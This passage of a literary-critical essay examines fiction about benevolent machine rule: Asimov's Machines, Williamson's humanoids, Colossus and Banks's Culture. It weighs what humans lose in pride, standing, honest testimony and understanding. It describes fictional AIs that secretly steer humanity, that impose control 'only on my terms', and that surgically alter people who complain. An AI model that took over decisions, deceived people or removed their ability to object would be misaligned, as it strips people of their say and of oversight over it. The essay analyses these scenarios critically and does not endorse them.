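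Calvin fears that the truth would hurt people's pride, and Colossus tells the world that pride is all it will lose. If pride is the only loss, it is a minor one, because ending war and famine surely makes up for it.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Szegeczowska admits that if Europeans are the North's economic vassals, it is humiliating "to have the fact advertised too blatantly". She is consoled that a group of Spaniards is buying the Almaden mines from a Northern company. But Byerley thinks it hardly matters who owns anything, because every owner has to follow the Machines. If he is right, the sale changes little except how the Spaniards feel about it.

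Losing the pride of being the best is also a fairly small loss compared with a famine. Williamson told McCaffery that "With Folded Hands" grew out of an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, radiation and extremes of temperature. When he looked at the fragment, he sensed how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and he called this the essence of the story. Sledge likewise says the humanoids must have given people "a mass complex of inferiority". Feeling inferior is unpleasant, but nearly everyone is already worse than someone else at nearly everything, and most people get used to it.

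People can also take pride in standing as equals, which doesn't require equal ability. Two people who share a flat may decide things together even though one is much cleverer. If the cleverer one starts making all the decisions, the other will probably feel hurt, and he will also lose his say in how they live. Making the decisions secretly, or giving him a pill that stops him minding, would restore his pride, but he would still have no say. In the same way, the Machines' secrecy and the humanoids' surgery can spare people's pride without giving them back a say in how they live.

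Colossus's own speech supports this. In the text that Sci-fi interfaces prints, Colossus says, "We can coexist, but only on my terms," just before telling people that freedom is an illusion. Whatever people feel about this, they have lost the power to propose terms of their own. In this case their hurt pride responds to a real change in their position, the kind that Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye is meant to detect.

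People who had more standing lose more of it, so the industrialists in the Society for Humanity stand to lose more than their workers do. A steelworker has always taken orders from somebody, and may be pleased that his director now takes them too. Colossus may also be right that people mind obeying a machine less than obeying another person, since the machine can't gloat. But workers could sometimes strike against a director or vote against a politician, and neither would help them under Colossus. The humanoids end inequality, as Sledge had hoped, but only in the sense that everyone has equally little to decide.

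### What contentment proves

Because he is afraid of surgery, Underhill tells his driver that he is perfectly happy. He would say this whether or not it was true, so it is no evidence that he is happy.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer starts by thinking that a person is as likely to be miserable as happy. In Two Rivers, 95 percent of both happy and miserable people say they are happy, because they all fear the same operation, so hearing someone say it doesn't change the odds. In the Culture, where nobody operates on people for complaining, perhaps 95 percent of happy people would say they are happy, but only 20 percent of miserable ones would. Hearing it there would raise the probability that the speaker is happy from 50 percent to about 83 percent (95/115).

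Sincere testimony can also mislead. The humanoids told Sledge that many men had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy. These men are truthful when they say they are happy, but their happiness, like Sledge's approval after his operation, is no evidence that life under the humanoids is good.

The doubt about Underhill doesn't apply to a Culture citizen's happiness, since she can complain as much as she likes. The doubt about the treated men still partly applies. She can give herself a good mood with her drug glands, so her mood on a particular day is weak evidence about the society she lives in. Banks's idea that widespread drug-taking would reveal a problem partly answers this, because an observer who can't trust people's moods can still see how often they choose to alter them.

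This works only if discontented people turn to drugs. If the Culture had made its people unable to feel discontent, there would be none to detect. Its people have altered their own genes to make themselves relatively sane, and their education continues until death. According to Banks, that education has to remind them regularly that their easy life isn't natural and must be appreciated and maintained, and the average citizen knows she is lucky. A sceptic could say that the Culture teaches people to be content with it.

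Still, telling people that others are worse off, if it is true, is very different from removing their memories. It also doesn't always keep them content. Gurgeh was bored, Linter stayed on Earth, and much of the Peace faction never came back. They are better evidence in the Culture's favor than any number of contented citizens, because they show that someone who grows up there can still find fault with it.

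People may accept a machine's rule simply out of habit. Colossus predicts that time and events will strengthen its position until believing in it seems the most natural state of affairs. This would probably happen after a few generations even if Colossus ruled dreadfully, because nobody would remember anything else. The Culture has had nine thousand years for the same habit to form. People from other societies occasionally join it, and because they can compare it with where they came from, their opinion would be worth more than that of someone born there.

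### Does anyone mourn not understanding?

When Byerley describes how the Machines were designed, Calvin wonders aloud whether it is time for her whole profession to die out, because "we can no longer understand our own creations". As a student she learned to construct robot brains on paper and predict accurately how they would respond, but some forty-five years later no human can check one. She remarks that Lanning and Bogert, who ran the company's research before Silver, are dead and never had such problems.

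She is old and tired, and the remark is at least half a joke. She seems to regret the end of her profession, since a robot psychologist who can't understand robots has nothing to do. She doesn't suggest that anyone else should mind, and by the end of the evening she is quite cheerful about not knowing where the Machines are taking people. Byerley minds more, but for a practical reason. He wants an explanation because an error that nobody understands might bring back war.

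Sledge complains instead that the humanoids forbade science because laboratories can be dangerous, and made scholarship needless because they could answer any question. Someone who only wanted answers would welcome this, so what scholars lost must be the chance to find things out for themselves. But Sledge mentions scholarship alongside sport and card games, as another activity that has become pointless. He also has good reason to be wary of knowledge, since a few pages of his mathematics ruined a planet. He thinks he should have been content with his thesis, "a pretty little project" on separating the isotopes of palladium.

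Colossus places little value on human understanding. It promises new machines that will solve all the mysteries of the universe for the betterment of man, but doesn't say whether anyone will be able to follow the solutions.

Banks's essay contains the warmest praise of understanding, mostly in relation to the AIs. He writes that "understanding is a process as well as a state", a passage from the unknown to the known. He thinks any self-respecting AI would hate a universe in which everything was already understood. The Culture has largely worked out the laws of physics, but most of the galaxy remains unexplored, so its AIs still have plenty to discover. When he discusses what humans need, he writes instead about feeling useful.

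His definition leaves room for humans. A student who works out an old proof for herself goes from not knowing to knowing, even if a Mind could have told her the answer. Banks values this kind of learning enough to count depriving a child of education as maltreatment. But no amount of study will let a human follow a Mind's most complicated thinking, and Banks doesn't mourn this. Forster came closer to mourning a loss of understanding in 1909, when he wrote about lecturers who are satisfied to describe the sea from other people's lectures. Those lecturers have lost their curiosity, but they could still have understood the sea if they had gone to look at it.

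### When the gains are the problem

A critic in The New Atlantis argues that nobody can tell a story about people who are perfectly nice and can instantly have everything they want, and that people without stories are "not really people in any sense recognizable to us". On this view, the damage comes from abundance and good behaviour, so giving the Culture's citizens more votes or telling them more of the truth wouldn't help.

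This argument is too quick to draw conclusions about people's lives from stories. A long and happy marriage might make a dull novel, but the couple would still be recognisable as people. The Culture's citizens also don't get everything they want, because a machine can supply a house or a diamond but can't make one particular person fall in love with another.

Banks concedes part of the point. He thought readers might find daily life in the Culture "either extremely peaceful or ultimately rather disappointing", depending on their temperament. Inventions hardly change it, and families may keep the same aircraft for several generations. He thought that having few children and few people who look old would add to the feeling of sameness. The critic also objects that the Culture's language trains its speakers in "correct" ideology. This charge is more serious because people might not notice what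 they had lost. A reader who commented on the piece was more favourable and called the Culture a sort of "computer-aided" anarchy. On that description, the Minds let people do without government.

Critics of *Colossus* mostly agree about what people gain and lose but disagree about whether the gain is worth the loss. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says people should risk a third world war to keep their autonomy, but whether they should depends on how likely the war was. Many people would accept a one percent chance of war to stay free of Colossus, but far fewer would accept a fifty percent chance.
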